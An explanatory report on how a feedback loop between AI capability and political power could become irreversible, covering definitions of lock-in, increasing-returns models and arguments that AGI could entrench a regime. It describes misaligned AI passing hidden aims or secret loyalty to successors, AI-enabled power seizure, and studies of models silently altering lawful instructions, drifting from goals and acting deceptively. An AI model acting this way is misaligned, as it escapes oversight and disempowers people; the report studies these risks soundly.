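# When a feedback loop between AI capability and political power becomes irreversible

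## What the loop is and what "irreversible" means

In a feedback loop between AI capability and political power, better AI gives a state, a firm or an AI system more political power, which in turn brings it better AI. This report calls that state, firm or AI system the "holder". Most of the concern is that the loop could end with one country, one company or one small group so far ahead that nobody could take its power away. Writers on AI governance call this outcome "lock-in" or "extreme power concentration". They disagree about whether it is possible, how it would come about, and even what would count as an example.

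The usual definition of power comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined it in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out "his own will despite resistance". That probability can rest on anything, so power doesn't require an office or an army. Weber used a separate word, *Herrschaft*, for the narrower case in which people obey commands. A big bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has *Herrschaft* only once it gives them orders and they follow. An AI company with great political power might well have it without giving orders, as the bank does. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts Weber's definition to AI, defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others.

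### How capability and power feed each other

AI capability brings power through money, military strength, surveillance and persuasion. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that as AI does more of the work, less income goes to workers and more to whoever owns the AI, and the owner can carry out projects that used to need many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Employers on that scale have to convince their staff that the work is at least acceptable, but they would not have to do this with an AI workforce. Armed forces that run on AI could let a government put down a revolt with few soldiers, or neutralise a rival's deterrent. Surveillance systems can identify people on camera and predict who is likely to protest. Persuasion is the least certain of the four.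 80,000 Hours imagines lobbying tailored to each member of Congress and AI advisers biased towards their makers, but concedes that people's defences against persuasion may already be quite good.

Political power brings AI capability through chips, energy, data, talent and favourable law. Chips are the clearest case because so few companies make or own them. By Stead and Hobbs' figures, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A government that can tell any of these companies whom to supply has a say in who builds the best AI. Governments also decide where power stations and data centres are built, which foreign researchers may enter the country and which mergers go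 through. They hold data about their citizens, which is useful to AI developers.

China is an example of a state in such a loop, and researchers have measured effects in both directions there. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched records of local unrest since the early 2010s with police purchases of facial-recognition AI and with the new software that the supplying firms registered. After unrest, local police bought more of the technology. Because police buy it where they expect trouble, the economists used variation in the weather to test whether it worked. Weather that makes unrest more likely had a smaller effect in prefectures whose police had already built up more AI. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference. In the other direction, firms that won a first police contract in an area with recent unrest were producing 48.6% more software two years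 later, for commercial customers as well as for the state, and their chance of starting to export tripled. One likely reason is that firms can also use government data to develop commercial products.

This is good evidence that the loop exists on a small scale. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. Facial recognition is also a much narrower technology than the general-purpose systems of 2026. Nor does the study establish whether each turn of the loop is bigger than the last, as it would have to be in a runaway loop.

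The best illustration of the loop for a firm is a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, in which the systems of a company called Apex AI learn to do AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all national AI development under a council. Because of its early lead, Apex gets three of the nine seats and the job of providing the council's security systems and AI advisers. Later the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a competitor 60% of the computing power behind US AI. The council, whose AI runs on Apex's technology, produces economic models that forecast collapse if the merger is blocked, and the president's proposal fails. Most of this is familiar corporate influence, except that the officials get their advice from the company they are supposed to restrain.

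An AI system could be a holder if it had aims its developers did not intend. If such a system did much of the research on its successor, it could pass on those aims. The successor would be more capable, so it would get more responsible work, which would give it more influence over the system after it. 80,000 Hours describes the same mechanism with a human beneficiary, where AI systems secretly loyal to one person pass that loyalty on to later generations. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman from the research organisation Forethought, says that misaligned AI systems could end up ruling the world if developers keep building more capable systems without learning to control them.

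### Increasing returns, path dependence and entrenchment

Economists say a process has increasing returns when each gain makes the next one easier. Brian Arthur worked out this idea for competing technologies, and Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued that politics is especially prone to increasing returns. Whoever wins authority can use it to rewrite the rules, so a small difference in resources between two groups may grow into a very large one.

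Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. Pierson used the term only for processes with increasing returns, but Page (2005) argued in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* that path dependence and increasing returns don't imply each other, and that constraints alone can make outcomes depend on history. If the supply of advanced chips is fixed, whoever buys first leaves less for everyone else, even if owning chips never makes it easier to get more. So a lead in AI could persist without a feedback loop.

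A holder of power entrenches itself when it makes its own removal harder. Levinson and Sachs (2015) point out in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* that it can do this without changing a constitution or election law. For example, in 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature cut back the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which generally fund and organise for Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Entrenchment is common in politics and comes in degrees, so signs of it are, on their own, weak evidence that anything irreversible is under way.

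Much of the argument about permanence assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI). Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define AGI as AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes among irreversible changes those that could be undone only with extreme losses, provided that they last and that they create or destroy something with no functional equivalent. Its example is electricity, which a society could give up, but a great many people would die. The literature on lock-in starts from stricter ideas of irreversibility, which conflict with each other.

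In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) wrote of humanity "getting locked into a bad set of futures". In the definition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote from the book, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". This can happen without a tyrant, as in Ord's category of "undesired dystopia", which *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions, describes as a world that people do not want but cannot coordinate to change.

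Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject Ord's definition because it depends on who counts as able to do what. An AI built to dislike a certain change might have every physical means of making it and still never make it, so it is unclear whether the change counts as possible. They instead define lock-in by how predictable the future becomes. Before the event, there is notable uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Afterwards, far fewer outcomes have any real probability, as judged by a hyper-informed observer who has seen the histories of millions of similar civilisations.

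The remaining meaning, from William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), is that those in power could change society but won't. MacAskill considers such cases central to what people mean by lock-in, and he prefers the predictive definition partly because definitions like Ord's exclude them.

Suppose a ruler governs the world through an army and police of AI systems that obey nobody else. The ruler could dissolve the regime with one order, so it is not locked in under a literal reading of Ord's test. If the ruler and any successor are almost certain never to give that order, the regime is locked in under the predictive definition, and this is the sort of case MacAskill describes. If the ruler is instead sincerely undecided about what the world should look like, the long-run future is still open, even though everyone else is just as helpless. MacAskill allows that a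 dictator might later cede power or reflect, but expects most to want to entrench themselves and few to hear much disagreement.

A world can also be locked in while much of it keeps changing. If the United States or China became a hegemon, a power that no rival can challenge, its system of government might later change dramatically, but its dominance would still have narrowed the range of likely futures.

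The predictive definition suits a feedback loop best because evidence can bear on how likely a holder of power is to lose it in a given year, and on whether that chance is falling. But its proponents admit that it does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a thoughtful society. MacAskill adds that no sharp line separates lock-in from a large amount of ordinary path dependence, so the point of no return may span years and have no exact date.

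The time scales are also very long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are interested in lock-in of values that lasts at least millions of years, and Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century*, counts change over millennia as the opposite of lock-in. By that standard, a dictatorship of three hundred years would not count as lock-in, even though many people would live their whole lives under it.

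### Concentrated power and permanent power

An actor can have overwhelming power and still lose it. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians and lost power within four years. Stead and Hobbs account for this in their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration, which has three requirements: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become structurally entrenched, in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". A company that captured most of the profits from AI but left voters and courts as strong as they were would meet only the first requirement.

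The requirement of entrenchment also goes some way to repairing Ord's test. Stead and Hobbs have in mind power that *others* cannot easily contest or override, so the ruler with the obedient army qualifies, free to resign or not. They list several ways in which AI could bring this about: leaders who no longer need a circle of officers and officials, a population whose labour and military service no longer matter, a lead that rivals cannot close, values that persist in AI systems after a leader's death, and a society that cannot function without the AI it has. Most of these would block a way in which entrenched power has ended before. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman survey such escape routes for states, and with the law added the list runs as follows:

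- A foreign power defeats the holder, or a visibly better life abroad makes the regime's own members lose faith in it.
- The ruling coalition, meaning the officers, officials and backers whose cooperation a ruler needs, changes sides or stands aside.
- Ordinary people rebel or withhold their labour, and the holder cannot suppress them.
- The ruler ages or dies, and the successor wants something different.
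- A new technology moves wealth or influence to other people, or helps new ideas spread, as the printing press did for Protestantism.
- An election, a court or a legislature removes the holder or breaks up its power.

There are three main views of how AI affects these routes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, and later MacAskill, argue that whoever holds dominant power could use AGI to close them and keep its aims in force for millions of years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and 80,000 Hours describe the fear that people could lose political influence without anyone seizing power, because the economy and the state would no longer depend on their work. Sceptics expect entrenched power to keep breaking down, because civilisation has always been in flux. MacAskill sets out this objection in order to answer it.

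## What increasing-returns models say about points of no return

"Point of no return" has an exact meaning in a well-known economic model by Brian Arthur, which he set out in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The model is about buyers choosing between two machines, which is very different from states and AI companies, but its assumptions are all explicit, so one can check which of them plausibly hold for political power.

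### Two technologies and a random walk

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each picks A or B and keeps it. Half the buyers are of type R, who like A better, and half are of type S, who like B better. A buyer's payoff has a fixed part, which depends on taste, and a part that depends on how many earlier buyers chose the same technology:

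| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type buyer | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type buyer | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B count the earlier buyers, and r and s are the value that each earlier buyer adds for a new one. Both values are positive under increasing returns, which are common because many technologies improve with use, as supersonic aircraft did once engineers had experience of flying them. Only the order in which the two types of buyer arrive is uncertain. Arthur attributes this order to "historical small events", meaning events too fine-grained for an observer to know about.

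Write x for A's lead, n_A − n_B. An S-type buyer abandons B when a_S + s·n_A is greater than b_S + s·n_B, which happens when

x > (b_S − a_S) / s.

Similarly, an R-type buyer chooses B over A when x < −(a_R − b_R) / r. Beyond either point, both types buy the same thing, so every purchase lengthens the lead and gives the next buyer more reason to do the same.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives an example in which buyers value their favourite technology at 2 more than the alternative and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value, so a lead of more than 20 settles the contest. If each earlier buyer instead adds 0.2 and ties go to the leader, a lead of 10 is enough. Until one technology has that lead, each type of buyer chooses its own favourite, so technology A's lead follows a random walk, going up or down by one with equal chances. The points +10 and −10 are absorbing barriers,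 which means the walk never comes back once it reaches one of them.

When A leads by x, the next purchase changes the lead to x + 1 or x − 1 with equal probability, so A's chance of winning at x is the average of its chances at those two leads. The chance must therefore rise in a straight line from 0 at −10 to 1 at +10, which gives (x + 10)/20. The expected number of purchases left before lock-in is zero at −10 and +10, and at each lead in between it is one more than the average for the two neighbouring leads. The solution is 100 − x².

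| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Expected purchases left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 5 | 75% | 75 |
| 9 | 95% | 19 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

Either A or B is certain to win, but no one can predict which at the start. When A is one purchase short of the barrier, B still has a 5% chance of winning. If the next purchase takes A to the barrier, B's chance falls to zero.

Small advantages change the odds a good deal. The explainer *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the formula for the case where one type of buyer is more common. If 55% of buyers prefer A, A's chance of winning from a level start is 88%. Strength of preference matters too. If R-types valued A at 4 more than B, B would need a lead of 20 before R-types would choose it, and A would win two times in three.

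Under diminishing returns, the same barriers limit a lead instead of locking it in. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, where the best dam sites are used first and each new dam costs more. Suppose each earlier buyer of a technology now subtracts 0.2 from its payoff. Once A leads by more than 10, even the R-types get a higher payoff from B and buy it, which reduces the lead. The market shares therefore settle at half each, whatever the order of arrival. With constant returns there are no barriers, but the lead typically grows only with the square root of the number of buyers, so the shares also even out. An early lead in AI is therefore weak evidence of lasting dominance unless there is separate evidence that returns are increasing.

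### What it costs to go back

Suppose A has won and a government wants to pay people to buy B. When A leads by x sales, an S-type buyer, who once preferred B, values A at 0.2x − 2 more than B. At a lead of 10 the difference is zero, so almost any payment would work. The payment has to be 2 at a lead of 20 and 10 at a lead of 60, rising by 0.2 with each further sale of A.

Winning back the S-types only makes each new buyer equally likely to choose A or B again. To make B catch up reliably, the government must also win over the R-types, who want a payment of 0.2x + 2. At a lead of 60, a payment below 10 changes nothing, one between 10 and 14 reopens the contest, and one above 14 sends every buyer to B. Arthur describes this as a razor's edge for a government that wants to keep both road and rail freight healthy, because small subsidies do not bring back the mode that has fallen behind and large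 ones drive out the mode that was ahead. Acting is cheapest at the outset, before the process gets near a barrier.

In *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) report simulations in which lock-in usually survived even when they changed the strength of the network effects by orders of magnitude. When they forced the market out of lock-in, it tended to cascade into lock-in on the other technology, although a large enough market could sometimes return to balance. The political equivalent would be a revolution that removes one entrenched holder of power and installs another.

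### Why politics is prone to self-reinforcement

Arthur named four things that produce increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning by use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations that come true because people act on them. All four occur in politics. Pierson argued that politics also has four features of its own that make self-reinforcement common.

Most political aims need many people to act together, so each person's choice depends heavily on what others are likely to do. Few people want to put effort into a party or a coup that they expect to fail, and finishing second may be worth nothing. Organisations that manage to attract enough support at the start therefore tend to last. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that, for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before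 1900, 19 had stayed above that threshold for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it in the late 1990s.

Many political institutions are also hard to leave. Someone with a bad boss can look for another job, but a law binds even people who dislike it. They adapt by learning skills and forming relationships that suit the existing rules, so they have more to lose if the rules change. Politics is also hard to interpret, because it has nothing like prices to show when a policy is failing, and people tend to filter out information that does not fit their beliefs.

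For the loop between AI and power, the most important feature is that those in authority can rewrite the rules, as Wisconsin's legislature did with the unions. Pierson considers this a distinct source of path dependence that Arthur's work on technology does not cover. In Arthur's model nobody owns A or B, and nobody can manipulate the contest, but a government can manipulate a political one. If A's supporters could halve the lead they needed, from 10 to 5, their chance of winning from a level start would rise from 50% to 67%.

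Pierson adds, drawing on John Gaventa's work on power in an Appalachian valley, that power can become harder to see as it becomes more unequal. When two sides are fairly equal, one has to defeat the other openly. As the gap grows, the weaker side expects to lose and stops trying. The number of protests or contested votes could therefore be a poor measure of how close a power holder is to a point of no return, because it may fall as the danger rises.

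Mistakes in politics are also hard to reverse. Political institutions seldom face a competitor that can take their customers away. Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on Social Security's finances, which he called "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010". And many rules are hard to change by design. Amending the US Constitution, for example, requires supermajorities. This inertia does not always favour those in power, however. Pierson explains, following the political scientist Terry Moe, that people in office often restrict what their successors can do because they expect to lose office, and that these restrictions may bind them too.

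Self-reinforcement does not have to end with one winner either. Pierson uses the example of an urn that starts with one red and one black ball. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. The early draws matter most, and the share of red balls eventually settles, but it may settle at 99%, 60% or any other level. Two AI powers could similarly settle at a stable but unequal division, with neither able to remove the other.

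Pierson wrote, "Asserting that the social landscape can be permanently frozen hardly is credible." In his account, change continues within limits until something wears down or overwhelms the feedback that sustained the old arrangement. Governments can sometimes force a change of path, as Britain did in moving to the metric system, though Pierson thinks this is much harder when switching is expensive. His case is mainly theoretical, and he concedes that such arguments are hard to test on whole countries because there are few cases and many variables.

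### A small model of the loop

Arthur's model has one quantity that feeds on itself, but the loop between AI and politics has two, which feed each other. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Let C be a holder's advantage in AI capability and P its political power, and let C' and P' be the rates at which they change:

C' = aP − dC

P' = bC − gP

From here on, a is redefined as how much capability the holder gains from each unit of power, for example through chips or favourable law, and b as how much power it gains from each unit of capability. The holder's capability advantage fades at rate d as rivals copy its methods and its chips go out of date. Its power fades at rate g, for example through lost elections and defections.

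To see when the loop grows, hold P fixed for a moment. Capability settles where gains equal losses, at C = aP/d. This much capability produces power at the rate abP/d, and power leaks away at the rate gP. So power rises only if ab/d is greater than g, or

ab > dg.

A holder grows only if the product of the two gains exceeds the product of the two losses. If the rates are constant, this condition doesn't depend on the holder's size, so either every holder grows or every holder shrinks. Feedback alone therefore does not create a point of no return.

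A threshold appears if the rate at which a holder's power leaks, g, falls as the holder gets stronger, as Pierson's argument about authority implies. Suppose g = 1/(1 + P), where P is the holder's power, and a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and d = 0.3. The loop then grows only when g is below ab/d, which is about 0.67, and this happens when P is above 0.5.

Two holders on either side of the threshold would look much alike at first. If one starts at P = 0.6 and the other at P = 0.4, each with the capability its power can sustain, the first gains power at a rate of 0.025 and the second loses it at 0.019. If time is measured in years, a holder just above the threshold takes eight to nine years to double its distance from it. The holder would therefore pass the critical point while its power was hardly changing, and the rapid growth would come later.

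The threshold also depends on how fast rivals copy. In this model it lies at P = d/(ab) − 1, so if faster copying raises d from 0.3 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1.5. A holder with a power of 1 was above the threshold and is now below it, without having been attacked. If d falls to 0.2, the threshold disappears and even the smallest advantage grows.

A large enough shock can still reverse the loop after it crosses the threshold, but not after it reaches one of Arthur's barriers. A holder with a power of 2 and the matching capability goes into decline if it loses more than 75% of both. At a power of 10, it would have to lose more than 95% of both. But if the holder with a power of 2 lost all its power and kept all its capability, its power would grow back. In this model, voting a company's allies out of office without reducing its AI lead would therefore achieve little in the long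 run.

These numbers are hypothetical. Nobody has estimated a, b, d or g for an AI company or a state, and they are unlikely to stay constant. The result depends on the assumption that leakage falls as power rises. If large holders made enough enemies for g to rise with P, growth would slow and then stop.

### QWERTY and the dispute over lock-in

Before Arthur, the prevailing view in economics was that markets choose the best technology. His 1989 article made that claim conditional, as Page put it in a later commentary, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*. The standard example of a market choosing badly is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes laid out in 1873 to stop the typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. In the economic historian Paul David's account, which Puffert summarises, typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger typing on QWERTY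 first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave more typists a reason to learn QWERTY. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s never became widely used, although some tests suggested that it was much faster.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the QWERTY story in 1990. They showed that the tests in Dvorak's favour were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman has estimated it at about 10%. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that retraining typists would never pay for itself, and Puffert accepts this claim. But they did not address David's explanation of how QWERTY won. The example is weak evidence that markets get stuck with bad products, and somewhat better evidence that an old accident can decide which product people use a century later.

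In 1995 they widened the attack by separating three degrees of path dependence:

- In the first degree, history decides the outcome, but the outcome is no worse than the alternatives.
- In the second, people regret the outcome, but they could not have foreseen it, or changing it would cost more than it was worth.
- In the third, the outcome is inferior and people could have put it right at a reasonable cost, but they didn't.

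Liebowitz and Margolis thought only third-degree path dependence would show that a market had failed, and they found no proven case of it. They argued that people can prevent such failures by looking ahead. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to the first buyer and B only 4, but B improves faster and overtakes A after 30 purchases. Buyers who look only at today's payoffs would choose A forever. An owner of B who expected it to overtake A could sell it below cost at first and recover the loss later.

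Puffert replies that people often cannot foresee the outcome, particularly with new technologies. Early railway builders served local needs and did not foresee a national network, so they chose different track gauges. Converting Spain's railways to the gauge of its neighbours would cost $5 billion by one estimate. David argued that third-degree path dependence is not a coherent idea. Pierson's answer, that the market remedies hardly exist in politics, is the most relevant to the loop. Nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for one. Patents and capital markets also depend on political institutions, so they cannot explain how good institutions come about.

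British coal wagons are a better example than QWERTY of how a society gets stuck with inferior equipment and later replaces it. The wagons were too small and in poor condition, and Puffert cites research by Peter Scott which found that replacing them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The wagons lasted until the state nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Once the property rights changed, they were replaced quickly. This legal change was possible because the people who benefited from the old rules did not control the legislature.

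The critique is about efficiency, so it is weaker against the loop than against QWERTY. A world under one permanent ruler could count as second-degree path dependence, in which everyone regrets the outcome but changing it is too difficult. Puffert points out that the three degrees don't account for who wins and who loses, which is usually the main question in politics. The critique's point about foresight still matters, because other states and companies can see a holder approaching a threshold and have good reason to combine against it while that is still easy. But the holder can also look ahead, and may find it easier to act alone than its rivals find it to act together.

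### Which assumptions rule out escape

The barriers in Arthur's model are absorbing because of several simplifying assumptions. Each buyer chooses only once, so an installed base cannot shrink. The benefit of a longer lead never runs out. No third technology arrives. Buyers do not coordinate, and they always choose the option with the higher payoff. None of these assumptions holds fully for political power. Supporters defect, large empires become hard to run, and oppositions organise.

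Arthur found that his main results still hold with more than two technologies and with unequal numbers of each type of buyer. But if the benefits of adoption level off, at different levels for each technology, two technologies can share the market indefinitely. For AI, this would mean that a lead stops being an advantage once everyone's systems are good enough for most purposes.

Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, replaced the two types of buyer with a bell curve of preferences and let network effects act from the first purchase. This left no fixed barrier, so they called a market locked in when its chance of returning to equal shares fell below 0.01%, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. Their definition is close to the predictive definition of lock-in, which also uses probabilities. When they switched off the increasing returns after lock-in, the market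 drifted back towards equal shares, so lock-in in their model depends on increasing returns continuing. A holder that gained power through an AI lead could likewise lose that power if the lead stopped producing it, even if nobody defeated the holder.

Dolfsma and Leydesdorff argue that lock-in depends on the market and the technology reinforcing each other, and that another force, such as political decision-making, can break the connection. A radically new technology from outside the market can also break it. Lock-in can occur locally among farmers, whose choice between chemical pesticides and predatory insects depends on what their neighbours use, because the chemicals drift across and kill the insects. Puffert notes that new pests and resistance to pesticides have sometimes upset such local lock-ins.

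Random shocks make a bigger difference to the argument. Suppose that, in the example with barriers at +10 and −10, one buyer in ten still picks B after A has won, whatever the payoffs. The barrier is no longer absorbing, since a run of such buyers could bring the lead back down. But when A is five purchases past the barrier, the chance that its lead ever falls back to the barrier is only one in 59,049, and that chance shrinks as the lead grows. If the lead cannot grow any further, perhaps because old machines wear out as fast as new ones sell, it is certain to fall back to the barrier eventually, although this would take about 83,000 purchases on average.

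The same arithmetic applies to a holder's hazard, its chance per year of losing power. If the hazard stays at 1%, the holder lasts a century on average and is certain to fall eventually. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly chances add up to only 2%, and the holder has a 98% chance of never falling. William MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" describes a holder that uses each period in power to secure a longer one. A loop can therefore be permanent without an absorbing barrier, but only if the hazard keeps falling quickly towards zero. If the hazard levels off above zero, even at one in a million a year, the holder will still fall eventually.

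## The view that AI could make entrenched power permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could let an institution pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution would have to store the goal without losing any of it, build AI systems that carry it out, keep those systems' aims from changing, and stop anyone or anything from destroying the arrangement.

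They claim that this is feasible, but they do not argue that it is likely, that many people would want such an institution, or that anyone could build one as soon as AGI exists. They also assume that the institution already has "uncontested military and economic dominance", perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up and arm it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes one route to such dominance, in which the first project to build AGI pulls so far ahead that it becomes a world government in practice.

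### Storing a goal without loss

Founders of states and religions have had to rely on writing, which preserves only a little of what they thought. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought of a technology they had never heard of. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind instead. This might be a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had spent a long time with the founders learning how they would want it to decide difficult cases. The institution's goal could be a ban on certain weapons, reverence for one religion, or a rule that voters make all the important decisions.

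Digital data can last because computers can compare copies and correct any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping on any given day, and the system resets all the copies to the majority value every night. A single copy would flip about 365 times in a million years. With nine copies, an error requires at least five to flip on the same day. The chance of even one error in a petabyte of data (about eight thousand trillion bits) over a million years is then about 0.04%.

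The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world and replace any that it lost. Redundancy also protects computation from errors. Several machines do each part of a computation and pass on the most common answer, and the extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard this step as solid.

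### Carrying it out without people

Rulers today have to delegate to people, who also care about their own survival and status. AGI could instead do every job an institution needs done to survive. The systems would have to be aligned, which here means that they competently pursue the institution's goal and depart from it only by honest mistake. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that nobody knows how to guarantee this. They expect aligning AI to become easier than securing people's loyalty, because developers can design an AI around one goal, test it in thousands of simulated crises, and perhaps read its internal computations.

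They also think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the alignment problem than AI companies do. It would need only human-level AI, and the AI's values would only have to be close to the founders' own. It could also use slow, expensive methods, since it could forbid everyone else from using faster, less reliable systems. A company or country in a race has to win with whatever alignment methods exist at the time.

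Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers can shape an AI system's goals, but not yet reliably. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from sometimes choosing seriously unethical ways to reach their goals in fictional dilemmas, a fault it had found the year before. Training Claude on about ten thousand examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas only reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma, worked at least as well and improved its behaviour more widely.

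This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give an AI lasting principles, especially because the benefits of teaching them survived later training. But in the same research, a model trained on scenarios like the test's could score almost perfectly and still misbehave more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. An institution that relied on testing would need to know that its tests covered the situations that mattered.

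Obedience is different from good conduct. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models lawful work orders, such as drafting payment terms or a personnel policy, and counted how often a model changed the instructions without mentioning it. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, together did so in 36% of cases, and the other thirteen did so in about 6%. Either rate would be far too high for a ruler who wanted perfectly obedient models. But the gap suggests that the rate depends on how a company trains its models, so a ruler who cared mainly about obedience could probably get more obedient ones.

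OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models over the previous six months. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) quotes the company's view that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

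These findings all concern models that companies built quickly and in competition with one another, so they are weak evidence about what a dominant institution could achieve with a century to work on the problem. They are much better evidence about the next few years, when anyone in power who handed their police and army to AI would be relying on systems with known faults.

### Keeping the AI's aims from changing

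Even a perfectly aligned AI might not stay aligned. People's values change as they age, go hungry, come under social pressure or hear new arguments. Designers could leave some of these causes out of an AI, but it would still have to learn about the world. If its goals sat in a separate part of the system, the institution could protect that part and let the rest learn. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if AGI is similar, learning something new could change its goals.

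Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can change. An AI assigned to preserve democracy would have to decide what "democracy" meant in a country where most citizens were software.

Current models do seem to mix goals with everything else. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that training an aligned model further for new tasks could unintentionally weaken its alignment, and that safety, factual accuracy and controllability were often among the qualities that declined most. A common remedy is to keep the new model close to the old one. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes training that rewards a model for satisfying current preferences and penalises it for moving away from earlier versions that behaved well.

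Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose a more drastic method, in which the institution keeps the original AI and starts a fresh copy for each important or unfamiliar decision. The copy has had no chance to drift, and it learns only what it needs to judge the case. Working systems would answer to supervisors that have learned less than they have, and the institution would often reset the working systems to a state it had already tested. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a simpler version, in which a regime saves a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its whole AI workforce with new copies.

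A restored original would still need to understand what its goal required. Current models are already good at this when the text is clear. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model given a written constitution gave the intended answer in 98.3% of 240 test cases. But the constitution settled most of these cases, and a model that knows what a rule requires may not act on it.

The greater difficulty is that someone has to brief the original, which after a thousand years would need to learn a great deal before it could judge anything. The briefing might pass on the drift that the original was supposed to detect. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found something like this on a small scale. They put AI agents in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, then sent them news and messages urging them to favour low-emission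 companies. They scored drift from 0, when all the money was in stocks that fitted the instructions, to 1, when all of it was in the others.

Every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, stayed at or near zero drift for all 30 rounds. In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini played the first 30 rounds, and a newer model then took over with a record of GPT-4o-mini's decisions. Several newer models drifted too, although they were still instructed to maximise profit. Some recognised the right goal but still failed to pursue it properly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the experiments.

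The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and the effect varied a lot when Menon and colleagues tried a simulated emergency room instead. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had also foreseen the problem. They suggest running many copies of the original, giving each a different summary of the evidence in a different order, and letting the copies discuss how to brief further copies. If the copies' verdicts depended on the order of the arguments, the institution would know something was wrong.

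Many copies can also vote. If each of nine copies has a 10% chance of misjudging a case, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand cases. Voting would work well against the random failures described in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work for long periods. In one test, capable models ran a simulated vending-machine business at a profit most of the time, but every model had some runs in which it started to fail and rarely recovered. But copies of the same model can share a flaw. If the same bad arguments mislead all nine, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, however many copies are added.

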